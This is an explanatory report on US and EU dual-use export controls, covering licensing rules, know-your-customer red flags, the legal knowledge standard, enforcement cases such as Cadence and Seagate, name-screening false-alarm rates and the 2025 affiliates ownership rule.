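# Know-your-customer duties and end-use monitoring for dual-use goods, and how recipients stay concealed

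## Dual-use goods, export licenses and the parties to a sale

Dual-use goods are civilian products, software and technology that also have military uses. They include machine tools, industrial chemicals, navigation sensors and the chips that train AI models. Governments seldom ban trade in them outright, since most buyers want them for ordinary reasons. They require a license for some sales, and they make sellers find out who a customer is and what the purchase is for, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). In end-use monitoring, officials or sellers later check that the goods reached the declared recipient and stayed there. KYC and monitoring both depend on identifying the end user, the person or organization that finally uses the goods. A buyer who expects a refusal has an incentive to order through another company.

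The legal definitions of dual-use goods are slightly broader than the everyday one. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 730*, the introduction to those rules, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or mass-destruction ones. The EAR also cover purely civilian goods and some military goods that don't warrant the State Department's stricter controls on arms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) has a similar definition. Under that regulation, emailing a controlled design to someone outside the Union is an export, and so is describing the technology to them over the telephone.

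An exporter cannot tell from the goods alone what a particular buyer wants them for. A fast analog-to-digital converter, a chip that turns an incoming signal into numbers, works as well in a military radar as in a hospital scanner.

### What creates the need for a license

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may carry out a transaction without a license unless US export regulations require one. According to BIS's *Part 732—Steps for Using the EAR*, whether a license is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Four kinds of rule use these facts to set the license requirements.

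A control list identifies goods by technical description. On the American list, the Commerce Control List, each entry has a classification number and usually performance thresholds, so a chip may be listed only if it exceeds a certain speed. BIS assigns each entry one or more reasons for control. For gravity meters, entry 6A007, the reasons are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99.

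Whether a listed item needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS publishes a Country Chart with destinations on one axis and reasons for control on the other, and an "X" in the relevant cell means the sale needs a license unless an EAR exception applies. The same chip can therefore need a license for one country but not for its neighbor. Embargoes apply more broadly, and virtually every export to Cuba needs a license. For Russia and Belarus, BIS separately lists goods that need a license, most of which are EAR99 and would otherwise ship without one.

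The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps lists of named parties. The best known is the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS granted 16 new licenses to companies on the list in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. Whether a listing also covers companies that a listed party owns has been in dispute. BIS published an affiliates rule in September 2025 and later suspended it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A denial order goes further than a listing. It takes away a person's export privileges and binds everyone who might deal with that person, and no license exception overrides it.

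A catch-all control requires a license because of the end use or end user, even for goods on no control list. In the EAR, General Prohibition Five forbids knowingly sending any item subject to the regulations to a prohibited end user or end use, such as a missile program, without a license. The prohibition covers even a pump classified as EAR99.

A seller can apply the first two rules mainly by checking the data sheet and the country. The other two depend on who the recipient is and what the recipient intends, for which the seller mostly has to rely on the customer's word.

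### The EU regulation and the Wassenaar lists

The EU system has the same basic structure. Exports of goods on a common list, Annex I, need an authorization from a national authority, and Article 4 adds a catch-all for unlisted goods. The catch-all covers use in weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and use as parts for military goods that left a member state illegally.

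An exporter's duties under Article 4 depend on what the exporter knows. If the national authority has told the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for such a use, the export needs an authorization. If the exporter is aware of the use but has not heard from the authority, the exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorization. A member state may also adopt a stricter law under which "grounds for suspecting" are enough. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes the information that member states have supplied about their use of this option. Exporters with the same suspicions about the same buyer can therefore have different duties in different member states.

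The third system, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only coordinates its members' controls. It began work in 1996 with 33 founding states and has a small secretariat in Vienna. It maintains agreed lists of arms and dual-use goods, and its members report certain transfers and refusals to one another. Members make decisions by consensus, and the WTO describes these decisions as politically binding. The arrangement issues no licenses and has no inspectors, and each member applies the controls under its own law and at its own discretion.

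Multilateral lists still matter because governments copy from them. Much of the detail in the American list comes from these lists, and the EU updates Annex I in line with its members' commitments in multilateral bodies. Even so, BIS told Congress that US controls and those of its partners remain out of line in certain areas, above all on chipmaking equipment and components.

### One sale, link by link

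In a hypothetical sale, a maker in Oregon sells 200 of those converter chips to a distributor in Texas, which has an order for them from an importer in Country B. A freight forwarder carries the chips to Country B for a factory that is supposed to use them. The chip is on the Commerce Control List, and the Country Chart has an X for neighboring Country C but not for Country B.

The maker designed the chip, so it has the technical facts needed to classify it under the control list. It knows the distributor well but knows little about the distributor's customers. Because it sells the chip within the United States, it needs no export license. It is still subject to General Prohibition Ten of the American export rules, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, move or service an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur.

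The distributor is the exporter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, the exporter must determine whether the sale needs a license and obtain one if it does. The distributor has the classification from the maker and the importer's name and address. It finds no X for Country B, finds neither the importer nor the factory on any list, and ships without a license. That decision may be correct, but the distributor knows only what the importer chose to tell it about the factory.

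The forwarder knows the route, the weight and the delivery address, but may never learn what the chips are for. Under BIS guidance, forwarders have compliance duties even when they act on other people's information. They are responsible for what they state in export filings and, like everyone else, may not proceed if they know of a violation. The distributor keeps its own duties when it hires a forwarder.

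Sometimes the foreign buyer picks the forwarder. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Combating the Fear of Routed Export Transactions* (2017) calls this a routed export, in which the buyer controls the movement of the goods and authorizes a US agent to handle the export and file the data. If the buyer also accepts responsibility for the licensing decision in writing, its agent becomes the exporter under the EAR. The distributor must then supply the chip's classification on request and pass on anything it knows that would affect the licensing decision. Routed sales are lawful, but they let the party best placed to know the real recipient, and potentially with the most reason to misstate it, choose who decides about the license.

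The importer takes delivery in Country B and knows whose order it is filling. Local law governs its daily business, but the US also claims jurisdiction over it, as explained below.

Only the factory knows the item's actual use. General Prohibition Ten also applies to the factory, since it forbids ordering, buying or using an item with knowledge of a violation, but US authorities may be able to do little about a factory in Country B.

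If the sale had needed a license, the distributor would have had to sort these companies into the roles that BIS defines for license applications. The purchaser is the party abroad that has contracted to buy. An intermediate consignee takes possession as an agent to pass the goods along, and can be a bank or a forwarder. The ultimate consignee is the principal abroad who receives the goods, here the importer. The end user receives and ultimately uses them, and cannot be a forwarding agent or an intermediary. An application that names a trading company as end user is therefore wrong unless that company means to use the chips itself.

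### Why US rules follow the goods

If the importer resells the chips to a buyer in Country C, sending them there is a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as an actual shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. The Country Chart has an X for Country C, so the importer needs a license from BIS, although it is not American and the chips left Texas months ago. If the chips stay in Country B but pass to a different user, or the factory puts them to a different use, the change is an in-country transfer under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*. This can also need a license, for instance when the new user is on the Entity List.

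A reexport that passes through one country on the way to another counts as a reexport to the final destination. The license requirement for the original sale also depends on the country of ultimate destination. If the chips were always bound for Country C, the distributor's shipment needed a license from the start, even if it was addressed to another country.

BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the EAR. All US-origin items are subject to the regulations "wherever located". Some foreign-made goods are as well, if they contain enough controlled American content. The threshold is 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a short list of embargoed and terrorism-designated countries. For example, if a foreign radio worth $1,000 contains $200 of controlled American chips, the EAR would not cover its sale to most countries but would cover a sale to Cuba. For some goods, including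 certain chipmaking machines, any amount of controlled American content is enough. The foreign-direct-product rules also cover specified goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants whose essential equipment derives from it, even if the goods contain no American parts.

This reach supports the purpose BIS gives for many controls, which is to deny items to countries or persons who might use them against US interests. If US authority ended at the first foreign port, any such person could buy through a company in the port city. The EU regulation makes no comparable general claim on goods once they have left the Union. It applies to acts such as exporting from the Union's customs territory, brokering from it, or passing through it. A converter chip that travels from Texas to Country B through a Dutch distributor can fall under both systems, and BIS notes that complying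 with the EAR does not excuse anyone from foreign law.

The United States claims authority over its goods after export, but BIS cannot enforce its rules abroad as it can in Texas. Its leverage over a foreign importer comes largely from the power to cut the importer off from American goods. That threat is serious for an established distributor but much weaker for a trading company set up last month.

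### Who judges first

BIS states that only "a relatively small percentage" of exports and reexports subject to the EAR require a license application, because many items are not on the control list, need a license for only a few countries, or qualify for an exception. In 2025 the agency processed about 30,500 applications, taking 62 days on average. Exporters first determine for themselves whether they need a license, and may classify their own goods without asking BIS.

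The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) puts authorized dual-use exports for 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3% of all goods exports from the Union. Most of the other 97% is presumably trade of no military interest, so the small share does not prove a gap in controls. Mulassano (2026) reported in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that member states counted 133,470 authorizations and notifications that year. Nearly 113,000 of them fell under general authorizations, which any exporter may use after meeting the published conditions. Individual authorizations, which are tied to one end user or consignee, covered €24 billion according to the European Commission, a little under a third of the total value. Authorities refused 487 transactions worth €200 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of the value they authorized.

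Even a license application starts from the parties the applicant lists. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer, to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. If the allegation is true, the declared buyers were not the real ones. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. Before shipment, usually only the seller assesses the recipient, and the seller's liability often depends on what it knew. BIS defines knowledge to include more than positive knowledge.

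## What the seller must know and ask

A distributor that sells an ordinary pump to a missile program without a license violates General Prohibition Five only if it has knowledge of the forbidden use or user. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. Phrases such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe" mean the same thing.

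The definition of knowledge doesn't set a percentage for "high probability". Knowledge also depends on what the particular seller was aware of, so a seller that honestly missed a sign any competitor would have caught may lack knowledge in the legal sense. The seller would still have to persuade investigators that it missed the sign rather than ignored it.

The EAR have contained the "awareness of a high probability" test since 1996. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, trace it to an anti-bribery law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which has contained the same test since 1988. In a bribery case a federal appeals court decided in 2011, prosecutors showed this awareness by circumstantial evidence. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatizations there were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports about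 his partner, and he had put shell companies between the two of them. None of these facts proves a bribe. Carlson and Huneke expect officials to build export cases the same way, using the government's published warning signs as evidence.

Some violations don't depend on knowledge. A distributor that ships a chip without a license to a country where the Country Chart requires one can face a civil penalty whatever it believed, though its state of mind affects the size of the penalty. Criminal liability requires willful conduct. The knowledge standard matters most for goods that would otherwise need no license, and for banks and forwarders that took part in a sale but weren't the seller.

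### From suspicion to a decision

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, describes how a company should act under this standard. By its own terms, it does not change or interpret the EAR, so skipping a step is probably not a violation in itself. However, the omission can help officials prove knowledge later.

A seller starts by looking for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. An order for 120-volt equipment from a country that runs on 220 volts is one example. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of training slides for exporters by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, reduces this stage to three questions: whether the customer is on a government list, whether the transaction makes sense, and whether there are any red flags.

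If the seller finds no red flags, it may generally take the customer's word and repeat the customer's statements in its own export filings. It has no affirmative duty to verify those statements unless the Export Administration Regulations expressly require it.

When a red flag appears, the seller must inquire about the end use, the end user or the country of final destination. Current guidance doesn't specify how thorough the inquiry must be. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a proposal the agency later withdrew, was more explicit. In it, BIS expected more from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment into an industry it knew well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. Suitable steps included questioning the customer or the end user, searching the internet and checking official reference sources, such as the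 international list of nuclear sites under safeguards.

The seller must not "self-blind". BIS's example is a company that tells its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the real end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and officials usually treat it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a salesperson who hears something worrying needs a way to pass it to someone senior.

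The seller then reassesses everything it has learned. If the red flag has an explanation, the sale may go ahead. In 2004 BIS gave the example of a customer who suddenly changes the delivery address. The change is suspicious, but a fire at the original site would explain it. If the seller can't explain the red flag and ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge. If it still has concerns, it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, usually in a license application, and wait.

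Carlson and Huneke advise that a company facing red flags can proceed safely only after due diligence establishes actual knowledge that evasion will not happen. This advice concerns litigation risk and goes beyond BIS's text, which requires a seller only to explain or justify a red flag. Few sellers could meet Carlson and Huneke's standard, since no inquiry can establish what a foreign factory will do with a chip next year.

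Letting sellers rely on a customer's word keeps ordinary trade moving, but it can also help a recipient stay concealed, because much of the seller's information comes from the buyer. An established importer with a plausible order and consistent paperwork raises no red flag, and a seller who believes that importer has done what the guidance asks. The know-your-customer duty therefore works best against buyers whose stories have visible gaps.

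### Red flags in the converter sale

By January 2026, BIS's list had 29 red flags. The first twelve date from the 1980s and apply to goods of any kind. They concern the customer, whether the product suits the buyer, the payment and the route. In the hypothetical sale, the Texas distributor can check each of these when an importer in Country B orders 200 converter chips. Suppose the importer says it is buying for a factory that makes hospital scanners.

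Warning signs about the customer include little or no business background, reluctance to discuss the end use, and evasive answers about whether the goods will stay in the country. For example, a distributor might find that an importer registered as a company eight months ago and refuses to name its client, a factory. Both are red flags, though the refusal may be innocent, because an importer that names its client risks losing that client to the distributor.

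BIS's example of an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business is a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Other warning signs are a product too advanced for the destination country, a buyer who wants the product without understanding its performance, and a buyer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance. A converter chip needs no installation, but a scanner maker would normally want samples and technical help before designing one into a machine, and this buyer has asked for neither.

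The size of the order can also be informative. One red flag for military parts is an order large enough to service a hundred machines in a country that has only two. Similarly, if a scanner uses four converters, 200 chips would equip 50 scanners, and the distributor can ask whether the factory builds close to that many.

One warning sign on the list is a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that would normally be financed. Kawasaki and colleagues add that freight forwarders should watch for a payer who has no apparent connection to the deal and is in a country other than the destination. In this case the money arrives by ordinary bank transfer, but from a company in neighboring Country C, where the chip would need a license.

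Warning signs in the delivery arrangements include vague delivery dates, an out-of-the-way destination, an abnormal shipping route and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The importer's delivery address turns out to be a forwarder's warehouse near the border with Country C.

The distributor now has to ask the importer for an explanation. A good reply might name the factory, explain that its parent company in Country C pays its bills, and show that the warehouse holds stock for the production line. If the factory confirms this, the distributor can reasonably ship. If the importer says only that the matter is confidential, the distributor should decline the order or apply for a license. The difficult case is a reply that names a real factory that has never heard of the order. Only a call to the factory would reveal this, and the current guidance does not expressly require one.

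In practice these facts would probably be scattered among several companies. The bank knows who paid, the forwarder knows about the warehouse, and the distributor's salesperson may have heard about a client in Country C. The law attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, but the guidance does not treat one company as knowing what another knows. It applies to "information that comes to your firm".

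### How the duty has grown

Newer red flags are much more technical. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, a December 2024 BIS rule on chips and chipmaking equipment, added eight. Companies had been asking BIS to name the plants that make advanced chips. BIS added more names to the Entity List at the same time, but told exporters they must keep looking for red flags beyond the listed names.

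Several of the eight red flags concern a recipient that has changed its name or moved its business. For example, a new customer may share senior managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List, or may ask for a product that the seller designed for a customer now on the list. Another red flag is a distributor that has no factory but orders chipmaking equipment that suppliers normally customize for the end user or install themselves. The distributor can't be the end user, so the seller doesn't know who is.

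Other red flags include a factory that orders tools more advanced than its production needs, and a request to service a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. A seller must also investigate when it has reason to doubt that someone obtained a required license for the item. A bridge or tunnel between a customer's building and an advanced chip plant is a red flag too, and BIS treats the two buildings as one facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion resolving the matter. The eight red flags also cover foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Certain machines may fall under US rules if they contain even one integrated circuit, and the seller must check.

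The older flags mostly describe odd behavior that any sales clerk could notice. A company needs engineers, account managers and servicing records to spot the new ones. A large equipment maker has all three, but a small distributor may have none.

BIS added two more red flags in 2025, and both have since lost force at least in part. Red Flag 28 concerns cloud companies that help foreign customers train AI models, and it rests on a classification for model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. BIS removed that classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Red Flag 29, on customers with listed owners, is suspended until January 10, 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

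General Prohibition Ten also applies to a bank that knowingly finances an illegal sale. In October 2024 BIS published guidance for financial institutions, recommending that they conduct due diligence on customers and continually review transactions for red flags. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* described the guidance as apparently the first formal indication that banks, American or foreign, could face BIS enforcement for their own violations.

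The guidance singles out four red flags that BIS considers may be enough by themselves to constitute knowledge, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Calibrating the Crosshairs* (2024), an article from a compliance-training company:

- a customer who refuses to give details such as the end user, the end use or the company's owners
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list
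- a company at the same address as a listed party, or at an address BIS has identified as high-risk
- a last-minute change that moves a payment away from a country of concern to a different country or company

This goes further than the general guidance, under which a red flag creates only a duty to ask. But banks can't easily see most other signs. The institute points out that a bank handling a wire transfer is unlikely to know what goods the payment is for. Trade-finance documents usually show more, including the consignee. In the converter sale, the distributor's bank would see a company in Country C paying a company in Texas, and might see nothing about chips.

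BIS can also warn a company directly about a particular party, and it described its methods in guidance published in July 2024 (BIS, 2024). *Russia Diversion Risk* (2024), by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, lists four: supplier-list letters, requests under an outreach program called Project Guardian, red-flag letters and "is informed" letters. Universities also receive such notices, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Issues Guidance Regarding Expectations for Companies and Universities*.

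An "is informed" letter has the strongest legal effect because it creates a license requirement for a particular transaction, so BIS doesn't have to prove what the company knew about the end use. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told the company it would need a license to sell its H20 AI chip to China. BIS can send such a letter quickly and without publishing the suspect party's name. Its main weakness is that it binds only the recipient, so a competitor without a letter may still fill the same order if it doesn't know about the end use itself.

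Under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips, a data center also raises a red flag if it will not provide enough information about its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### The safe harbor that BIS withdrew

A seller that has asked and received a plausible answer still can't be sure BIS would agree with its judgment. In 2004 the agency proposed a way to find out in advance. The seller would first obtain any license that the goods or destination required, check the parties against government lists, and identify and resolve any red flags. It would then tell BIS what the red flags were and how it had resolved them. If BIS agreed, or said it would not respond, the seller would be safe from enforcement over those red flags. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

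The protection would not cover a seller that actually knew, or was actually aware that a violation was more likely than not, or one that had withheld important facts. BIS could also respond with an "is informed" notice. The seller could not apply for a license for the same sale while its report was pending.

The same proposal would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" in the definition of knowledge. A seller would have been treated as knowing something if a reasonable person in its position would have thought it more likely than not. BIS called the change in wording a clarification, saying that companies already treated the two phrases alike.

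The SBA Office of Advocacy (2004), which represents small firms before federal agencies, disagreed. It cited court decisions that treat "more likely than not" as the ordinary standard of proof and "high probability" as a stricter one. On that reading, a seller who thought there was a 60% chance of diversion would have knowledge under the new definition but might not under the old. The office appears to have the stronger argument. The reasonable-person test would also have exposed to liability a seller who honestly missed the signs.

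BIS received 18 comments, nine of them from associations, and withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006. It concluded in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006) that the changes would not clarify the public's responsibilities or make the regulations more effective. Commenters had called the safe harbor long and complicated, and several predicted that few firms, if any, would use it. Some said applying for a license would be simpler and probably faster.

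The withdrawal also left exporters without some useful detail. The proposal would have raised the number of red flags from 12 to 23. The additions included a consignee address in a free trade zone, a customer that spells its name differently on different shipments, and a post office box where businesses normally use street addresses. None of these three is on the January 2026 list, although all are directly relevant to detecting a concealed recipient.

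### The European test

The EU's catch-all for unlisted goods depends on whether an exporter is "aware" of a forbidden use. The regulation doesn't define the word and has no equivalent of the American clause on high probability. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on exports of cyber-surveillance goods interpret the same word as positive knowledge. Under that interpretation, a mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but the exporter must still gather enough information to judge the risk.

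This makes the EU's basic threshold higher than the American one, at least on paper. Suppose a Dutch distributor received the converter order and the chip was not on any EU control list. A silent importer and a payer in Country C would probably not make the distributor aware of a forbidden military use. EU rules allow national laws to use the stricter test of "grounds for suspecting", under which the same facts could trigger a duty. An American distributor would have to ask questions before deciding whether the answers left it aware of a high probability of such a use.

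An EU exporter that is aware its goods are intended for a restricted use must let its national authority decide whether the export needs a licence. But an American seller may decide for itself that a red flag has an innocent explanation, and officials may never hear of it.

Carlson and Huneke cite a commentary by Jan Dunin-Wasowicz and Gonzalo Saiz, who argue that existing EU rules let the Union sanction those who help others evade its sanctions on "reasonable suspicion", informed by red flags. That standard governs whom the EU may sanction, not when a dual-use exporter should stop a sale.

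### What a seller gains and risks

The seller earns its profit whether or not the chips reach the declared factory. It pays a penalty only if officials detect the diversion and, where the rule depends on knowledge, can also show that the seller knew. A seller that cared only about money would therefore ship a suspicious order when

profit > (chance of detection) × (chance of proving knowledge) × penalty.

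Suppose the 200 converters sell for $5,000 each, or $1 million in all, and the distributor makes a $200,000 profit. The real buyer is a missile program in Country B, so the sale is illegal only if the distributor knows that. If the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $2 million, the distributor breaks even when the two chances multiplied together equal 10%. The probabilities below are invented to show how the incentive changes with the distributor's conduct.

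| What the distributor did before shipping | Chance of detection | Chance of proving knowledge | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing and left no evidence of avoiding the answer | 30% | 25% | $150,000 |
| Asked nothing because of a company policy against asking | 30% | 50% | $300,000 |
| Asked, got a bad answer and shipped anyway | 30% | 90% | $540,000 |

In the first row the expected penalty is less than the profit, so the distributor ships. If it had asked and received a bad answer, shipping would no longer be profitable and it would lose the $200,000. A distributor that expects a bad answer has a financial incentive not to ask. The rule against self-blinding is meant to remove that incentive. It succeeds in the second row, where the policy left evidence, but it can do little about a salesperson who never raises the subject.

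The model leaves out criminal charges, loss of export privileges, the consciences of the people involved and damage to a company's reputation. These may outweigh any fine for an established company, but they matter less to a trading company with little to lose.

Penalties can be large when officials can prove their case. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. That was the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value, which implies about $126 million of goods. After a customer was added to the Entity List, the companies had moved assembly and testing to South Korea and wrongly treated the machines as foreign-made. Even with the maximum penalty, a seller that keeps half the price as profit would break even if it had a 25% chance of paying.

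In April 2023, BIS announced a $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate for unlicensed sales to Huawei. It valued the drives at about $1.1 billion and described the penalty as more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on them. On those figures, a company that weighed only the fine against the profit would have expected to gain from the sales if it thought its chance of being fined was well below one half.

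Neither company was dealing with a hidden customer, nor was the German manufacturer Bosch, which paid about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and software for Huawei. BIS found that Bosch knew Huawei was the end user, and that Bosch's small US export compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule. Bosch had reported itself, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

The case closest to one with a concealed recipient involves Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. Its customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Cadence's legal team had found red flags connecting the two and worked to end the relationship, but the company later exported to another associated entity. In July 2025 Cadence admitted 61 violations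 and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, with penalties and forfeitures totaling $140 million.

The findings of Cadence's own lawyers helped show that the later exports were knowing violations. If the lawyers had never looked, this would have been harder to prove. The case fits the incentive problem in the model, but one case can't show how often the problem arises, and enforcement records don't include sellers that never asked and never got caught.

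Older evidence also suggests that few sellers take their suspicions to the government. BIS searched its records for 2003 and found 149 businesses that had applied for the kind of license a seller needs because of what it knows about an end use or end user. That figure leaves out sellers that had doubts and turned the order down, so it can't be used to measure how many sellers ignored their doubts.

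More enforcement staff would raise the chance of detection. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS received $44 million more for enforcement and technology protection in fiscal 2026, and that its budget request for 2027 would more than double the enforcement team.

Industry's objections are about cost and vagueness. In 2004 the SBA Office of Advocacy warned that small exporters would pay for lawyers and staff training. The American Bar Association's international lawyers feared that cautious firms would apply for licenses they didn't need and ship late as a result. BIS had argued in the proposal that its training cost only $75 to $350 and that companies already had to make such inquiries. Neither side had measured the full cost of compliance. BIS's figure covers a course but not the hours staff spend investigating orders.

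Complaints about vagueness have persisted for two decades. Commenters on the 2004 proposal said that BIS was adding red flags without explaining when each one applied. Exporters of chipmaking equipment later asked BIS to name the plants that worried it. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) complains that the November 2026 rule on remote access now requires chip sellers to know their customer's customer, and that BIS regards the underlying prohibition as having applied since 2023.

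Exporters have a fair case for published lists, since a company can check a name in seconds and may need days to investigate a suspicious order. But a list doesn't identify a recipient that orders through an unlisted importer. In those cases the government still depends on the seller's judgment, even though the seller usually has no right to inspect the recipient's factory.

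## Checking names and tracing owners

A seller's cheapest check is to compare the parties' names with government lists. US agencies keep several, and the Consolidated Screening List combines them into one file that anyone can search. BIS encourages exporters to screen customers against it and to research new or unfamiliar customers thoroughly, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*.

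The consequences of a match depend on the list. The Military End-User (MEU) List works like the Entity List but covers a narrower set of goods. The Unverified List names companies where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not complete an end-use check for reasons outside the US government's control. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, and BIS adds its own license requirement for some of them. A bank may still serve a company that faces only BIS restrictions, but BIS advises banks to weigh a listing heavily.

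Some entries on the Entity List are addresses where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, such as the offices of firms that register companies for others. A seller needs a license to ship to anyone operating at a listed address, whatever name they use.

Selling to a listed party without the required license is a violation even if the seller doesn't know the party is listed, so in practice sellers have to check names against the lists.

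### How names match

In the converter sale, the Texas distributor would search the lists for the importer, the forwarder and the factory, because the license requirement applies whether a listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. Searching only for exact names would miss too many matches, because a Russian or Chinese company has a registered name in its own script and may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Screening software usually scores how similar two names are and flags any pair above a threshold.

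One simple measure of how similar two names are counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from one. Suppose the list contains an invented Russian company called Yurvek. The Russian letter Ю can be written as "Yu" or "Iu", so the company might sign an order as Iurvek. That name differs from Yurvek by one letter in six and scores 83%, but so does Burvek, the name of an unrelated company. No threshold on this score can catch Iurvek and let Burvek through. An address or a registration number can tell them apart if both the list and the order include one.

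Better name matching doesn't help when the buyer is a new company. A search correctly finds no match for an importer registered eight months ago under a new name at an ordinary address, because nobody has listed it. Under the rules now in force, a listing covers the listed company and any branch in the same country that is not legally separate from it. A separately incorporated subsidiary isn't covered unless BIS lists it too. BIS has described the result as piecemeal work, because after it lists one subsidiary, the owner can set up another.

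A name search also won't show the red flags that such a company may raise. A salesperson or an engineer has to notice them.

### Why most flags are false

Some screening services check addresses, company records and shared directors as well as names to look for fronts, which are companies that buy on behalf of a listed party. Even when these services work well, most of their alerts are false alarms because fronts are rare.

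Suppose an exporter has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are fronts, and its screen flags 80% of the fronts and 2% of the honest customers. The screen catches 16 fronts and misses four. It also flags about 2,000 honest customers, so about one in 126 flagged customers is a front.

In general, if *b* is the share of customers who are fronts, *d* the share of fronts that the screen flags, and *f* the share of honest customers that it flags, then

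share of flags that are real = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 0.0002, so the share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *f*. Perfect detection would add only four real flags, and 99% of the flags would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave 16 real flags among about 216, or about 7%.

A flag still raises the chance that a customer is a front about fortyfold, from one in 5,000 to one in 126. That is enough to justify a closer look but not a refusal. If each review takes half an hour, the flags would take one employee about six months to review. An employee who has just cleared a hundred honest companies in a row may well clear a front by mistake.

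A second check on the flagged customers clears most of the honest ones. Suppose the exporter telephones each declared factory, and the calls also expose 80% of the fronts and cast doubt on 2% of the honest firms. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 13 fronts and 40 honest customers remain, so one in four is a front. The calls also miss about three fronts that the first check caught.

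These figures are invented, and the 80% is generous. A search of names alone would catch almost none of the fronts set up to evade it, and would still raise false alarms over similar names.

### When ownership counts

In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025), which extends the restrictions on listed parties to any unlisted foreign company they own 50% or more of. The rule covers owners on the Entity List, the MEU List and part of OFAC's list. BIS took the 50% threshold from OFAC, which had long applied it to companies owned by sanctioned parties, and argued that exporters already knew how to comply.

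The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. The National Law Review gives the example of two companies on the Entity List that hold 30% and 20% of a third. Neither stake reaches the threshold alone, but together they do. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. In BIS's example, one owner needs a license for everything, which BIS will presumably refuse, while the other needs a license only for goods on the control list. The jointly owned company falls under the first owner's restrictions, even if that owner holds only 15% and the other 35%.

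Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership, because a company that is covered through its owners counts as a restricted owner itself. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a buyer, the rule covers the buyer, although the listed company's share of the buyer's profits is only a quarter. With one more half-owned company in the chain, the share would be an eighth and the rule would still apply.

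| Who owns the foreign buyer | Listed parties' overall stake | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of the buyer | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% and chooses most of the directors | 49% | No |
| A listed company owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of the buyer | 49% | No |

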